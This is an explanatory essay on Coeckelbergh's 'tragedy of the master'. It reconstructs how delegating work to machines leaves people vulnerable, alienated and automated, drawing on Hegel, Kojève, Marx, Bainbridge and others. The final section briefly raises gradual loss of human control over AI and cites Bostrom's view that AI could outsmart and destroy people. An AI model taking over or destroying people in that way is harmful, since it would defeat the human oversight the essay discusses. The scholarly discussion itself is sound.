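# Coeckelbergh's "tragedy of the master": how automation makes people dependent and vulnerable

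## What is the tragedy of the master, and what does it take from Hegel?

The tragedy of the master is an argument about automation from the philosophy of technology. In *The tragedy of the master*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2015) argued that humans remain masters, but that masters who hand their work to machines risk becoming vulnerable, alienated and automated themselves. He considered this the main problem, whereas many people have warned that robots and artificial intelligence will enslave humans. He based the argument on a few pages by the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831), and later in the same article he questioned the argument.

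The article came out in September 2015, when such warnings were in the newspapers. Coeckelbergh's first note cites "Meet your replacement", which the astronomer Martin Rees had written for *The Daily Telegraph* that May. Rees warned of a "post-human future" in *How soon will robots take over the world?* (2015), dated a week later. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015), he wrote that people who think about advanced AI disagree about how fast machines will overtake humans, but hardly about whether they will. Coeckelbergh's references also include Wendell Wallach's book *A Dangerous Master* (2015), subtitled "How to keep technology from slipping beyond our control". The master in Wallach's title is technology, whereas Coeckelbergh keeps people in that role and asks what it does to them.

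Coeckelbergh draws on the section "Lordship and Bondage" in Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), known in an older English translation as *The Phenomenology of Mind*. Hegel works through one outlook after another and tries to show that each fails by its own standard, a method called immanent critique. In *What's Wrong with the Master?*, Saunders (2025) stresses that Hegel's complaint is therefore that mastery does not give the master what he wanted from it, which is different from saying that it is wrong to own people.

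Hegel calls the two figures *Herr* and *Knecht*, which translators have rendered as lord and bondsman, or master and servant. The popular use of "slave" owes much to the French of Alexandre Kojève, who used *maître* and *esclave* in the 1930s lectures that became *Introduction to the Reading of Hegel* (1947). Love of All Wisdom's *How not to read Hegel* (2019) points out that "master and slave" is an ideal translation of Kojève but a poor one of Hegel. Arthur (1983), in *Hegel's Master-Slave Dialectic and a Myth of Marxology*, considers "servant" the correct word. Siep (2014) is less strict in *Hegel on the Master-Slave Relation*, writing that *Knechtschaft* need not mean slavery, but that Hegel's bondsman has no rights and no contract, and so has a much lower standing than an employee. Coeckelbergh grants in a note that "master" and "servant" may be the better pair, but keeps "slave" to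 match the popular discussion.

### The story in "Lordship and Bondage"

Hegel starts from the claim that a self-conscious being exists "only by being acknowledged", meaning that another self-conscious being has to recognise it as one. This recognition must be mutual: "Action from one side only would be useless". Kojève illustrates the desire for recognition with a medal and an enemy's flag, which are useless to an animal but which people will risk their lives for because other people want them.

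When two such beings meet, each is sure of itself but sees the other as just another living object. To prove that it is more than a living thing, each has to show that it does not cling to life, so it risks its own life and tries to kill the other. If one of them dies, the fight has achieved nothing, because the dead cannot recognise the survivor, who is still sure of itself but has no one to confirm it.

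The fight can also end in surrender. One fighter, terrified of death, learns that life is as essential to him as his standing as a free being, and gives in. In Kojève's reading, the loser "has preferred slavery to death", while the winner does better to spare his opponent's life and consciousness and destroy only his independence. This leaves a master, a slave, and the things they both need.

The slave now works on the things. They resist him, and he can reshape them but not make them vanish. The master has put the slave between himself and the things, so he meets them only after the resistance has gone. To use an example that isn't Hegel's, the slave deals with a stony field and an oven that heats unevenly, and the master gets bread. He enjoys it, in Hegel's words, "without qualification and without reserve".

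The master now has a slave who acknowledges him and feeds him, but he lacks the recognition he fought for. He wanted an independent being to confirm his own independence, and he has made the other dependent by enslaving him. Proper recognition would require the master to do to himself what he does to the slave, and the slave to do to the master what the slave does to himself. Neither does this, and Hegel calls the result "one-sided and unequal".

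Meanwhile, fear, service and work change the slave. Fear of death has unsettled everything in him that seemed fixed, and service makes him set aside his own wants day after day. The things he shapes outlast his work on them, and by seeing his own activity in them he acquires what Hegel calls a "mind of his own". Hegel thinks all three are necessary. Without work, the slave's fear stays "inward and mute", and if he works without having felt that fear, he gains only "a piece of cleverness".

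In Hegel's story, the slave does not revolt and nobody frees him, though readers who know the story by reputation may expect a revolt. The next stage of the book is Stoicism, an inner freedom of thought that, as Arthur notes, is compatible with any social position.

### Two ways for a master to fail

The master is dependent, and the recognition he receives is worthless. Saunders distinguishes these two failures by drawing on the Hegel commentators Stephen Houlgate and Robert Stern.

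The master thought of himself as independent, but he lives off the slave's work. Saunders is careful about how much this dependence amounts to. A master needs a slave in order to count as a master, but that is trivial, in the way that a man who kicks a bicycle every time he passes it "depends" on the bicycle's owner. Relying on the slave for food, and for every dealing with the material world, is more serious. Even then, Saunders observes in a footnote, one can ask what would happen if the slave stopped working. The dependence is strong if the master would wither away because he can no longer do the work, and weak if he could do it himself but prefers not to. Hegel does not say which he means, and the difference matters a great deal for an argument about automation.

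The master also wanted recognition from a free being, but he gets it from someone he regards as a thing. Kojève calls this an "existential impasse" because the master can get others to recognise him as master only by enslaving them, which makes their recognition worth nothing to him.

The master's dependence and the worthlessness of the slave's recognition could each occur without the other. A master who learned to bake his own bread would still be recognized only by slaves, and one who was truly satisfied by his slaves' good opinion would still go hungry when they stopped working. The remedies differ too. Learning to do the work might cure the dependence, but the recognition would remain worthless until the master treated the slave as free. Philosophers dispute whether either failure has to trouble a master who never wanted independence or respect, and Stephen Cunniff, in the *European Journal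 of Philosophy*, denies that the standard accounts of these failures have any basis in Hegel's text.

### Why the slave's work matters

Hegel defines work as "desire held in check" in A. V. Miller's English translation, the one Coeckelbergh lists. A hungry man who eats satisfies his desire, but the satisfaction fades soon after the food is gone. If he cooks for someone else instead, he has to wait and work within the limits of his ingredients, and he ends up with something outside himself that other people can see. The master has only the eater's kind of satisfaction. Arthur writes that, "if you like", it is the master who is a slave, because he serves his appetites and they leave nothing behind.

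Kojève made this the centre of the book. He argues that idle mastery is a dead end and that "History is the history of the working Slave". The master "can be killed; he cannot be transformed", since he already has the position he risked his life for and has no reason to become anything else. The slave learns by working, becomes master of nature, and will one day rule in the technical world his work has made. In *Studies on Marx and Hegel*, Kojève's contemporary Hyppolite (1973) likewise describes the working slave as eventually dominating the master, through products that last.

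That is a good deal more than Hegel wrote. Magrì (2016), in *A Note on Some Contemporary Readings of Hegel's Master-Servant Dialectic*, traces the long habit of reading the chapter as a freestanding essay on human nature or society back to Kojève's lectures. Siep reports that some recent scholars doubt that the chapter concerns social practices or historical processes at all. So an argument that relies on the slave's education through work, and on what the master misses by not working, has firm support in a few paragraphs of Hegel and much more emphatic support in Kojève.

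Arthur calls it a myth that Marx took his theory of alienated labour from Hegel's master and slave, though many books assert it. In his manuscripts of 1844, Marx discusses the *Phenomenology* at length and singles out three of its sections and its last chapter for praise, but he never refers to the master and slave passage. He praises Hegel for understanding man as the result of his own labour, but then complains that "the only labour Hegel knows and recognizes is abstract mental labour", which would be an odd thing to say if he had the slave in mind. Kojève put a line of this praise at the head of the translation he published in 1939, but left out the words that follow it, where Marx says that Hegel "sees only the positive and not the negative side of labour".

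Marx was mainly concerned with the negative side of work. In *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, he writes that the wage worker "sinks to the level of a commodity" and grows more wretched the more he produces. Hegel thought work could form a person even in servitude, but according to Arthur, Marx thought workers would recover themselves in their work only when the mode of production changed.

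Coeckelbergh cites Marx's 1844 manuscripts and *Capital*, but not Kojève. His argument needs the idea, shared by Hegel, Marx and Kojève despite their differences, that people become who they are partly by working on the world. If so, it is fair to ask what happens to people who stop. In his answer, Coeckelbergh also applies alienation to the master, who has no work, rather than to the worker, as Marx did.

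### People as masters, machines as slaves

In Coeckelbergh's version, people are the master, the machine is the slave, and nature is what the slave works on. Robots have had this role from the start. In *Social Robotics and the Good Life*, Loh and Loh derive the word "robot" from the Czech *robota*, which can mean forced labour, and credit Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921) with first using it for humanlike machines in human service. They add that the idea of an artificial slave later guided the development of robotics. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom Coeckelbergh cites, proposed in 2010 that robots should be slaves.

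The comparison between users of automation and Hegel's master depends on a narrow definition of work. For Coeckelbergh, work is "mixing one's labour with nature". Someone who delegates a whole task to a machine and then only monitors it is not working in this sense, even if the monitoring fills the day. The machine stands between that person and the soil or the timber, as the slave stood between Hegel's master and the field.

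Coeckelbergh's way of assigning the roles of master and slave fits the users of a machine better than its makers, and other ways are possible. Hyppolite names the tool and the machine alongside the product in which the slave's work survives. The essay *Hegel on labor and freedom*, which applies Kojève to technology, treats technology as a kind of collective labour. On that view, the people who design and build machines would be closer to the slave, since they shape the world and find themselves in what they make, and the machine would be one of the things they shape.

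The tragedy of the master also leaves out parts of Hegel's story. People and machines do not fight for recognition, and the machine does not surrender out of fear of death. Hegel's point about dependence carries over easily, because the machine's owner lives off work he does not do. Recognition is harder to apply, since an ordinary machine cannot recognize its owner even in the one-sided way that the slave recognizes the master. The ending also differs, because Hegel's slave gains a craft and a mind of his own through the work that the master avoids, whereas nobody gains these when the work is done by a machine with no self to form.

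## How does handing work to machines harm the master?

Coeckelbergh thinks automation harms masters in three ways. They become vulnerable because they depend on machines that can fail them. They become alienated, losing touch with nature and with other people. And they become automated, which most likely means that they start to act like machines themselves. He also considers what this means for power, knowledge and experience. The numbered steps for each harm are a reconstruction in this report's words, connecting his notes, his examples and a later interview to Hegel's story.

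### Why supervising a machine is not work

The owner of an automated factory may still have to supervise and repair the machines. Coeckelbergh says in a note that repair meets his definition of work, "mixing one's labour with nature", but supervision doesn't. He adds that repair is "a less alienated relation" and involves know-how, the practical skill people gain by doing a task. For example, a mechanic has to remove an overheated bearing that a supervisor only reads about on a screen.

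The phrase recalls John Locke, who argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people come to own things by mixing their labour with them. Locke counted the turf his servant cut as his own, so for him a master could mix his labour with nature through a servant's work. Coeckelbergh's argument holds only if a machine's digging doesn't count as its owner's labour, because otherwise the owner would still be working and would have lost nothing.

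Taken literally, the definition excludes many kinds of work. Teachers work on pupils, planners on timetables and novelists on sentences, and none of these is nature in the ordinary sense. A broader sense of "nature" could include them, but then it would be hard to exclude the screens and alarms that a supervisor deals with. The definition also treats repair oddly, since replacing a bearing counts as work but correcting the robot's software apparently doesn't, though both take know-how.

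The difficulty shows up in DREAM, a European project on robots for the therapy of autistic children, for which Coeckelbergh led the ethics research. *There will always be a place for humans* (University of Vienna, 2016) describes the project alongside an interview with him. The robot interacts with the child and assesses the child's behaviour by itself while a therapist supervises. By the definition, the therapist isn't working when she supervises, but she wasn't working when she treated the child herself either, because she wasn't mixing her labour with nature. We therefore can't use the definition to identify what she gives up by letting the robot treat the child.

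Hegel's story suggests a better test of whether an activity counts as work, which is whether something resists the worker. The slave learns from this resistance, and *Hegel on labor and freedom* describes such labour as "intelligent effort" that turns what is given into what the worker has imagined. Teaching a pupil who doesn't understand a lesson meets this test, as does rewriting a paragraph that is hard to get right. Planning also counts if the planner has to deal with how the plan turns out, but watching a machine that hardly ever goes wrong does not. This wider definition keeps the contrast Coeckelbergh wants between supervision and repair but makes it a matter of degree, because a supervisor who has to correct the machine every few minutes is doing some work.

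### The vulnerable master

1. People hand a machine a whole task whose results they need.
2. They stop doing the task, so they gradually lose the know-how, and newcomers never acquire it.
3. The machine may fail or stop, or someone else may control it.
4. People who need a result and can no longer produce it themselves are exposed to harm if that happens.
5. Therefore, people who hand such tasks to machines become vulnerable.

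The second step, the loss of skill, is the most important. It offers an answer to Saunders, who worries in *What's Wrong with the Master?* that the master's dependence is only weak. A man may at first simply prefer not to cook, but after enough years he can't, and his children have never learned.

The best support for this step comes from engineering research that Coeckelbergh cites. In "Ironies of automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined the people who run automated industrial plants. She pointed out that designers automate because they consider human operators unreliable, but leave those operators the tasks they couldn't automate. Usually that means watching the system and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching because they can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. They also get worse at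 taking over because the skill fades without practice, yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than the routine job did.

Bainbridge noticed that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned by running a plant by hand, experience their successors would not have. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, train on a simulator.

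The New Atlantis' *The Tools of Their Tools* makes the same point about pilots, following the writer Nicholas Carr, who argues that automation has dulled their skills. It retells two plane crashes, including that of a Bombardier Q400 flying from Newark to Buffalo in February 2009. When the plane warned of a stall, the captain pulled back on the controls, which is the wrong response. Carr's explanation is plausible, but pilots also stalled planes before they had autopilots, and one or two crashes can't show how much automation contributed.

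People can also be vulnerable without having lost any skill. A bank's clerks might all remember how to do the sums by hand and still be unable to process a day's payments without computers, because there are too many. Bainbridge's remedy would not help the bank, although it would help the pilots.

Losing a skill may do no harm. In the University of Vienna interview, the interviewer asks Coeckelbergh about people who can no longer read maps. He answers that he can't ride a horse, and "nowadays that is not a problem", presumably because he has other ways to get about. He would be stuck if cars and trains all stopped, so his vulnerability depends on whether he has an alternative when one machine fails.

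Coeckelbergh's earlier book on vulnerability, *Human Being @ Risk* (2013), has the phrase "vulnerability transformations" in its subtitle. The phrase suits automation, which replaces some vulnerabilities with others. Farm machinery, for example, spares people back injuries and bad harvests but exposes them to fuel shortages and broken parts. The five steps show that automation makes people vulnerable in a new way, but not that it makes them more vulnerable overall. Navon (2021), in *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, grants that robots may bring dependence and alienation, and calls this "the price of freedom from our burdens".

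The consequence for power is easiest to see in the third step. A farmer who can't repair his tractor is still master of the machine, but he depends on the dealer and has to accept the dealer's price and wait for the dealer's mechanic.

### The alienated master

1. A machine that does a whole task stands between its users and the things and people that the task concerns.
2. The users stop dealing with these directly and meet only what the machine delivers or displays.
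3. People get to know their surroundings, and to care about them, largely by dealing with them.
4. Therefore, users who delegate become estranged from nature and from other people.

Coeckelbergh calls the loss of direct contact "distance". In earlier work on financial technology, he argued that electronic communication tends to increase distance by letting people act from far away and by creating "social and moral distance". In the article, he applies the idea to automation, where the machine may be in the same room as its owner.

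The distance depends on how much the machine takes over. Coeckelbergh compares full delegation with a surgeon who operates on a patient through a remotely controlled robot. The machine mediates, but the action stays in the surgeon's hands "to an important degree", so there is less distance. Remote control can even reduce distance, as when people use a robot to explore and experience a planet they could not otherwise reach. Coeckelbergh adds, however, that some feeling of alienation may remain because the contact is indirect, and that the people at the controls are still "highly dependent on the technology". The surgeon therefore avoids much of the alienation but little of the vulnerability, which is a good reason to treat the two harms separately.

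In the University of Vienna interview, Coeckelbergh says that drivers who follow a navigation system are so busy getting from A to B that they "might not see things next to the road", and might miss "a vulnerable human being". He worries that with more machines between people and their environment, they relate less to their surroundings, to each other and to the natural world. He also gives the example of self-driving cars, where a cyclist can't relate to the driver as a fellow social being because the driver is an algorithm.

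The navigator fits the four steps less well than it seems to. The driver delegates only the choice of route and still steers, brakes and looks out for cyclists, so by the standard of the surgeon's case the distance should be small. A taxi passenger, who delegates everything, could look out of the window the whole way and see more of the street than any driver. The device changes where the driver's attention goes. Handing over a task can either narrow attention or free it, so the argument needs a reason to expect narrowing.

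That reason has to come from the third step, which also brings in the consequences for knowledge and experience. Coeckelbergh's references include Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927), in which a carpenter understands a hammer by hammering with it and learns much less by staring at it. If people know things mainly in this way, the taxi passenger sees the street but doesn't know it as well as someone who has to find the way through it. Sabl had already applied Hegel to computers in *False Frankensteins*, drawing on his point that a slave knows better than his master how things behave and what can be made of them. An owner may have excellent reports about his fields and still not know what a farmhand knows from walking them. The claim that he also cares less about them is psychological, and Heidegger's example doesn't support it.

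### The automated master

1. Machines take instructions and give results in fixed forms.
2. People who delegate to them fit their remaining activity to these forms: they follow the route, answer the prompt and approve the result.
3. People who mostly respond to prompts use their own judgment less and less.
4. Therefore, masters who delegate come to act automatically themselves.

This is the most conjectural of the three reconstructions. Coeckelbergh mentions in a note his talks on "the automation of the social", and "the automation of human beings" was a topic when he discussed the master–slave dialectic on the podcast Philosophical Disquisitions. The navigator is again a fitting example, since the driver goes where "the machine is directing us".

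The driver keeps a master's authority, because he chose the destination and can switch off the navigator, which has no purposes of its own. Yet he follows its directions turn by turn, like someone under orders, so he may seem to have become the slave, which is the fear Coeckelbergh set out to replace.

In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher reaches a similar conclusion without using Hegel. In his terms, a moral agent takes responsibility for what he does, while a moral patient is someone others can benefit or harm. People are both, but Danaher thinks they can act more like one or the other. He compares agency to a muscle that wastes away without exercise. In one of his examples, an algorithm recommends that an official refuse someone welfare payments on suspicion of fraud. If the official doesn't understand the grounds and isn't able or inclined to question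 them, he is "little more than a 'rubber stamp'".

Danaher's example supports the third step but also limits it. An official who understands the recommendation and sometimes overrules it exercises judgment, even though he is only supervising. Coeckelbergh's definition of work can't distinguish him from an official who approves every recommendation without thought, because neither mixes his labour with nature. This harm therefore depends less on whether people supervise than on whether they know enough to disagree, which partly depends on the know-how they lose by delegating.

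Danaher expects serious harm only if machines take over in paid work, in government and in private decisions together, leaving people no other occasions to act responsibly. If only cars drive themselves, people lose one such occasion and may find others. He argues that existing trends point towards the wider takeover, but this is an extrapolation. So is the harm to the automated master, since someone who obeys a navigator on the way to work may use a great deal of judgment once he gets there.

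### Coeckelbergh's response

In the University of Vienna interview, Coeckelbergh says the solution is to change and regulate certain technologies so that people can use them "in an engaged way", rather than to ban them. He thinks citizens and intellectuals now mostly complain about technology, and he wants them to take part in developing it. The surgeon's robot might be an example of engaging technology, since it extends what she can do while she still does the surgery herself. A navigation system designed on the same principle might tell drivers to turn at the church, so that they have to look for it.

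The article's references also point in this direction. They include Hazeltine and Bull's *Appropriate Technology* (1999) and two books from 1973 that influenced the appropriate technology movement, which favours small, simple tools under local control. In *Small Is Beautiful*, the economist E. F. Schumacher borrowed a distinction between a carpet loom, which holds the threads while the weaver's fingers make the carpet, and a power loom, which does the human part of the work itself. In *Tools for Conviviality*, the social critic Ivan Illich called for tools that people can work with rather than tools that work in their place. He thought the attempt to replace slaves with machines had failed because it ended up enslaving people. Coeckelbergh disagrees with him about the outcome but proposes much the same remedy.

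In the later paper *Skillful coping with and through technologies*, Coeckelbergh builds on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's account of skilled activity to develop a general view of handling technology that recognises the importance of know-how. He also criticises Dreyfus for treating tool use as the only way to think about technology. This criticism matters for the remedy because a driver doesn't handle a self-driving car as a weaver handles a loom, so advice to build better hand tools is of little help to a passenger.

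Engaging technologies would mainly help with alienation and the loss of judgment. They would do less for vulnerability, since a surgeon who has learned to operate only through a robot can't operate when the robot breaks down. The regular practice Bainbridge recommends would help such a surgeon, and so would a machine that the hospital's own staff could repair. Schumacher wanted equipment simple enough for people to maintain on the spot. Maintaining it would also give some of its owners work in Coeckelbergh's sense.

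## Does the argument survive the objections?

Later in the article, Coeckelbergh argues against himself. He thinks that the fear of enslavement by robots and his own worry about masters both come from a habit of thinking in terms of masters and slaves. He questions that habit and objects to what it assumes about how people relate to technology.

### Calling machines slaves

Joanna Bryson defended calling robots "slaves" but later gave up the word. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she explained that she meant "servants you own", and she held that a robot can be a servant without being a person. She worried about people who see robots as persons. In the mid-1990s she worked on a humanoid robot that didn't function at all, yet colleagues told her, unprompted, that it would be wrong to unplug it. She thought such sympathy takes time and money that people could spend on each other, and lets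 a machine's makers and operators blame the machine for their own actions. She therefore wanted builders to make robots to which owners have no obligations, with mass-produced parts and backed-up memory, so that nobody would hesitate over whether to save a person or a robot from a fire.

In *Clones Should Not Be Slaves*, Bryson (2015) wrote that she no longer used the line "robots should be slaves" in talks, because nobody can say "slave" without invoking the word's human history. In an interview for Imaginary Worlds' *The Robot Uprising*, she said she regretted using the line as a title. People had taken her to mean that robots could be human and that we should treat them badly anyway.

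The philosopher David Gunkel objects to more than the word "slave". In his book *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), he calls proposals like Bryson's "Slavery 2.0". Smith (2023), in a review of the same title, quotes his warning that extending one culture's idea of slavery to others "risks reproducing the injustices and injuries of colonialism". Gunkel also criticises the division of everything into persons and things, which Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2026) call the main organising principle of Western moral and legal philosophy. Bryson relies on that division when she classes robots as things. Smith says that Gunkel offers no alternative solution and wants to make better questions possible.

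Gunkel is right about the word "slave", as Bryson's change of mind suggests. She wanted to say that robots are not persons, but a slave is a person whom someone else owns. She can make the rest of her case with "servant" or "tool", however, and so can Coeckelbergh. A farmer who depends on a harvester is vulnerable if it breaks down during the harvest, whatever he calls it. Bryson's advice to builders would help him, since he could quickly get a machine working again if it had standard parts and a stored copy of its software. But he would then depend on the company that stores the copy.

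The comparison with slavery would become more serious if machines came to matter morally for their own sake. Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that shaping the desires of such AI systems to make them willing servants would impair their autonomy, and that this is a moral reason not to create them. Bryson doesn't want anyone to create them either, but she reassures readers that people choose a robot's goals and need not program it to mind ill treatment. If a robot turned out to matter morally, Bales would object to that kind of design, and the harm to the robot might well be worse than any harm to its master.

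### People and machines as one working unit

In the argument about masters, the person who gives orders and the machine that carries them out are separate parties. Coeckelbergh describes an alternative in a later essay for APA Science, *The robots may come, but the cyborgs are already in the office*. He complains that people discuss automation as a choice between human workers and machines that replace them, when the two can also work together and change each other. He calls these combinations cyborgs and thinks many people already work this way.

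One of Coeckelbergh's examples is e-mail, which has changed when people work and what they do all day. Answering it has become a large part of the job and has spread into their free time. He compares new software to the conveyor belt, which introduced new "choreographies of work", and asks whether the algorithm, the company that profits from it, or the worker is the director. He expects the changes to be slow and mostly invisible, because the software has no human form and few people understand what it does. Workers who don't understand it have little power to shape their own work, and he fears they will become "zombie workers".

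Bryson suggested that readers who dislike the idea of having a servant could think of a robot as an extension of themselves, because its only goals come from its owner. E-mail poses a problem for this view, because an e-mail program has no goals of its own either, yet it has changed how its users spend their days in ways that many of them never wanted.

If Coeckelbergh is right about the office, his argument about masters covers only part of automation. It starts from someone who hands over a whole task, but a clerk with a full inbox has handed over very little. Software sets the order and pace of her work, so she has something like the automated master's problem, but she is neither idle nor in charge. She may be just as dependent as the owner of an automated factory, since she can't do her job when the system is down. The cyborg picture is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that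 people remain masters than to the claim that they become vulnerable. But Coeckelbergh supports this picture with familiar examples and doesn't measure how much control office workers have lost.

### Recognition from a machine

Hegel's master fails partly because a slave's recognition is worthless to him. An ordinary machine can't recognise anyone, so this part of Hegel's argument seems not to apply to automation.

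Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from the French colony of Martinique, doubted that Hegel's account of the master applied even to real slave owners. In *The Black Man and Hegel*, Fanon (1952) agreed that people need recognition from one another. But as the philosopher Brandon Hogan explains, Fanon distinguished Hegel's master, who seeks recognition from the slave, from the colonial master, who seeks only work. The colonial master has no reason to be disappointed that the slave's respect is worthless, because he never wanted it.

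Fanon's point doesn't affect the other half of Hegel's argument, that the master depends on the slave's work. A planter who wants sugar and doesn't care about respect still has no sugar when the cane cutters stop working. Similarly, someone who buys a dishwasher wants clean plates, not recognition from the machine, and she still has a problem when it breaks. This dependence is enough to support the argument that automation makes people vulnerable.

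The philosopher Nolen Gertz nevertheless thinks that recognition can involve machines. His *The Master/iSlave Dialectic* (2016) argues that a technological object can take the place of the other person in Hegel's story, and gives the example of soldiers who name their robots, protect them and risk their lives to save them. Gertz developed the idea in a 2018 article, which Juchniewicz (2024) examines in detail in *Towards (Unilateral) Recognition of "the Technological Other"*. In the 2018 article, Gertz makes what he calls "a seemingly illicit move" by reasoning that the other only has to "appear to be a consciousness", since neither of Hegel's two self-conscious beings can look inside the other when they first meet.

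Gertz explains the soldiers' behaviour by solidarity, in the philosopher Axel Honneth's sense of the respect people show for each other's work and contributions. The robots dispose of bombs that soldiers would otherwise have to dispose of themselves, and the soldiers come to see them as members of the team. Juchniewicz doubts this, pointing out that a cash machine does a bank clerk's job, but it is very unlikely that anyone would risk their life for one. The soldiers might have grown attached to their robots because they were lonely or under great stress.

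Juchniewicz instead attributes the attachment to the robot's vulnerability and resistance. A robot can break, but someone who wants to destroy it has to use violence, and she thinks this combination makes people respond to it morally even if it feels nothing. Her cash machine example is also a problem for her own account, because thieves do break into cash machines and have to use considerable violence to do it. Shared danger may explain the soldiers' attachment better than either theory.

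Juchniewicz also argues that recognition need not be mutual. She draws on the philosopher Arto Laitinen's idea of "adequate regard", in which one party can recognise another by responding to features that matter morally, even if the other never knows. In this sense people can recognise an animal, a work of art or a robot. But the master in Coeckelbergh's argument would need the machine to recognise him. Juchniewicz does consider recognition by machines, and mentions facial recognition systems that fail to identify some people as human, which can damage how those people see themselves. But she also notes that Honneth distinguishes identifying someone from respecting them. By that distinction, a gate that opens when it detects its owner's face has identified him but not respected him.

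If Gertz is right that a machine only has to seem conscious, an owner might enjoy his machine's apparent admiration, but it would come from something he owns and can switch off. That is very close to the situation of Hegel's master, so Gertz's reply would give the owner a second way to fail.

The master can also turn to other people for recognition. In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society*, Saunders considers a community of masters who recognise each other while still keeping slaves, an idea he takes from the philosopher Allen Wood. People who own machines can recognise each other without wronging anyone, provided that the machines leave them time for each other. But Bryson writes in a 2010 paper that people have limited time and attention for social life, and that robots are tempting company because their owners can turn them off or delete the memory of an embarrassing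 moment. She cites the political scientist Robert Putnam's account of the decline of social ties in the twentieth century, and suggests that radio, television and computer games used up people's drive to socialise. Her explanation fits the timing, but she doesn't test it, and she adds that online social networks have since brought some human contact back.

### When dependence does harm

If the argument rests on dependence, its success depends largely on Saunders's test of whether the master could do the work himself if he had to. A man with a washing machine passes, since he can wash a shirt in the sink tonight. But the test needs a time limit. Suppose a town's waterworks run automatically and its reservoir holds two days' supply. If its engineers needed three months to relearn how to run the plant by hand, they could in one sense do the work themselves, but the town would run out of water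 first. For Coeckelbergh's purposes, dependence is strong when people would need the result of the work before they could recover the skill or get that result another way.

The result of the test also differs between one person and a whole society. Hardly anyone in a city can grow enough food to live on, and this was true before farms had robots. People have depended on bakers and plumbers for centuries without thinking of it as a tragedy. For the argument to hold, automation has to make this dependence worse in some particular way, and one possibility is that machines fail together. If one baker falls ill, people can go to another, but a fault in the software that runs every oven in the country could stop all the bread at once. Bakers also train apprentices, so the skill outlives them. A society that automates its ovens could keep some bakers in practice, as Bainbridge recommended for plant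 operators, and it would then depend on the automated ovens less than most of its members do.

Saunders suggests that a master might be content to depend on his slave. His mastery defeats itself only if he wanted complete independence. This is a good objection to Hegel, who tries to show that the master fails by his own standard. It does less damage to Coeckelbergh's claim about vulnerability, because people who never wanted to be independent of the waterworks still go thirsty when it fails. But the word "tragedy" then loses some of its force, because people can accept that automation exposes them to a risk and still think the risk is worth taking.

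If Cunniff (*European Journal of Philosophy*, 2026) is right, Hegel doesn't support Coeckelbergh's argument at all. Cunniff rejects both the recognition-based and the dependence-based readings of Hegel's master. He argues that the master wants unconstrained power, and that the closest he can get is complete control over a slave, whom Aristotle regarded as a "living tool". Control becomes the master's highest end, but he can have it only in the form of the slave, whom he considers a mere means. He therefore gives absolute value to something he holds in contempt. Cunniff compares him to King Midas, who couldn't eat after getting his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold.

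This reading looks promising for machines, since a machine really is a tool. Aristotle made the connection in a passage that Slow Media's *The Army of Technological Slaves* quotes. He imagined instruments that work on command, such as a shuttle that weaves by itself, and concluded that masters would then not need slaves.

Most owners of machines don't have Midas's problem, however. A manufacturer who buys an automatic loom values it because it makes cloth. Controlling the loom was never her highest end, so no conflict arises. Cunniff's reading would better fit a manager who automates a workshop at a loss because he can control machines without the arguments he gets from workers. He values control above anything he could use it for, and he gets it only over things he doesn't respect. Coeckelbergh's worry is much wider, since it includes people who only want the cloth. For them he has to rely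 on evidence like Bainbridge's, which holds regardless of what Hegel meant.

### Who the master is

The people who order automation, those who use it and those who lose work to it are often different, but Coeckelbergh writes that "we remain masters" as if they were all the same. Suppose a supermarket chain replaces its cashiers with self-service tills. The owners never worked a till, so they have no skill to lose. The cashiers lose their wages and eventually their skill, though they didn't delegate anything. The shoppers now scan their own groceries, so they do more work than before. According to the argument about vulnerability, people hand over a task, stop doing it and lose the know-how, but no single group in this example does all three.

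One could save the argument by applying it to society as a whole, which does lose a skill when its last cashier retires. But the harms and benefits would still fall on different people, and if the machines failed, their owners could best afford an alternative.

Coeckelbergh recognizes this difficulty. He rejects the talk of masters and slaves as a description of people and machines, but he thinks it draws attention to relations among people, especially to power and to the connection between automation and unemployment. Marx made a similar point in *Capital* when he wrote that a machine immediately becomes the worker's competitor. In the essay on cyborgs, Coeckelbergh mentions the danger of mass unemployment and asks whether human waiters and schoolteachers will be available only to the rich. That would reverse his argument about alienation, because the people with the most machines working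 for them would also keep the most human contact. He also worries that employers could use surveillance technology to exploit the employees who remain.

Bryson's example of an unstaffed railway station shows how people can become vulnerable without being masters of anything. The ticket machine may serve passengers in more languages than a clerk could, but when a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or to find them a taxi to the airport. The railway company saves on wages and no longer has to provide the help that a reasonable clerk would have given. The passengers depend on a machine they neither own nor control, and the people who set its budget also decided what it could do for them.

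Bryson hoped that more and more people would own robots, so that everyone could spend less time on dull tasks. Wider ownership would answer part of the objection, because a cashier who owned a share of the tills would get some of what the chain saves on wages. She might still miss the work. In Honneth's account, as Juchniewicz summarises it, people gain esteem through their abilities and what they contribute to their community. Someone who does this mainly through her job would also lose other people's recognition if she lost the job. How much she would lose depends on what else her community values, since people also earn esteem by bringing up children or running a football club.

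Saunders argues that a master's main wrong is dominating a slave, and that this matters more than whether he fails on his own terms. People don't dominate the tills they use, but an employer who uses software to time his staff's every movement may well dominate them. By Saunders's standard, the worst wrongs of automation would be those that some people do to others with machines. Coeckelbergh's proposal for technologies that people can use in an engaged way might help the remaining staff if they had a say in the design, but the cashiers who have already left would need other work or an income.

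## Does it help explain how people could gradually lose control over AI?

Coeckelbergh considers "the invisible, slow changes" more dangerous than a sudden takeover by machines, because they alter both technology and people before anyone notices. In the 2016 University of Vienna interview, he responded to a question about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks AI could become smarter than people and destroy them, by saying there would be no "quasi-religious turning point" at which machines take over.

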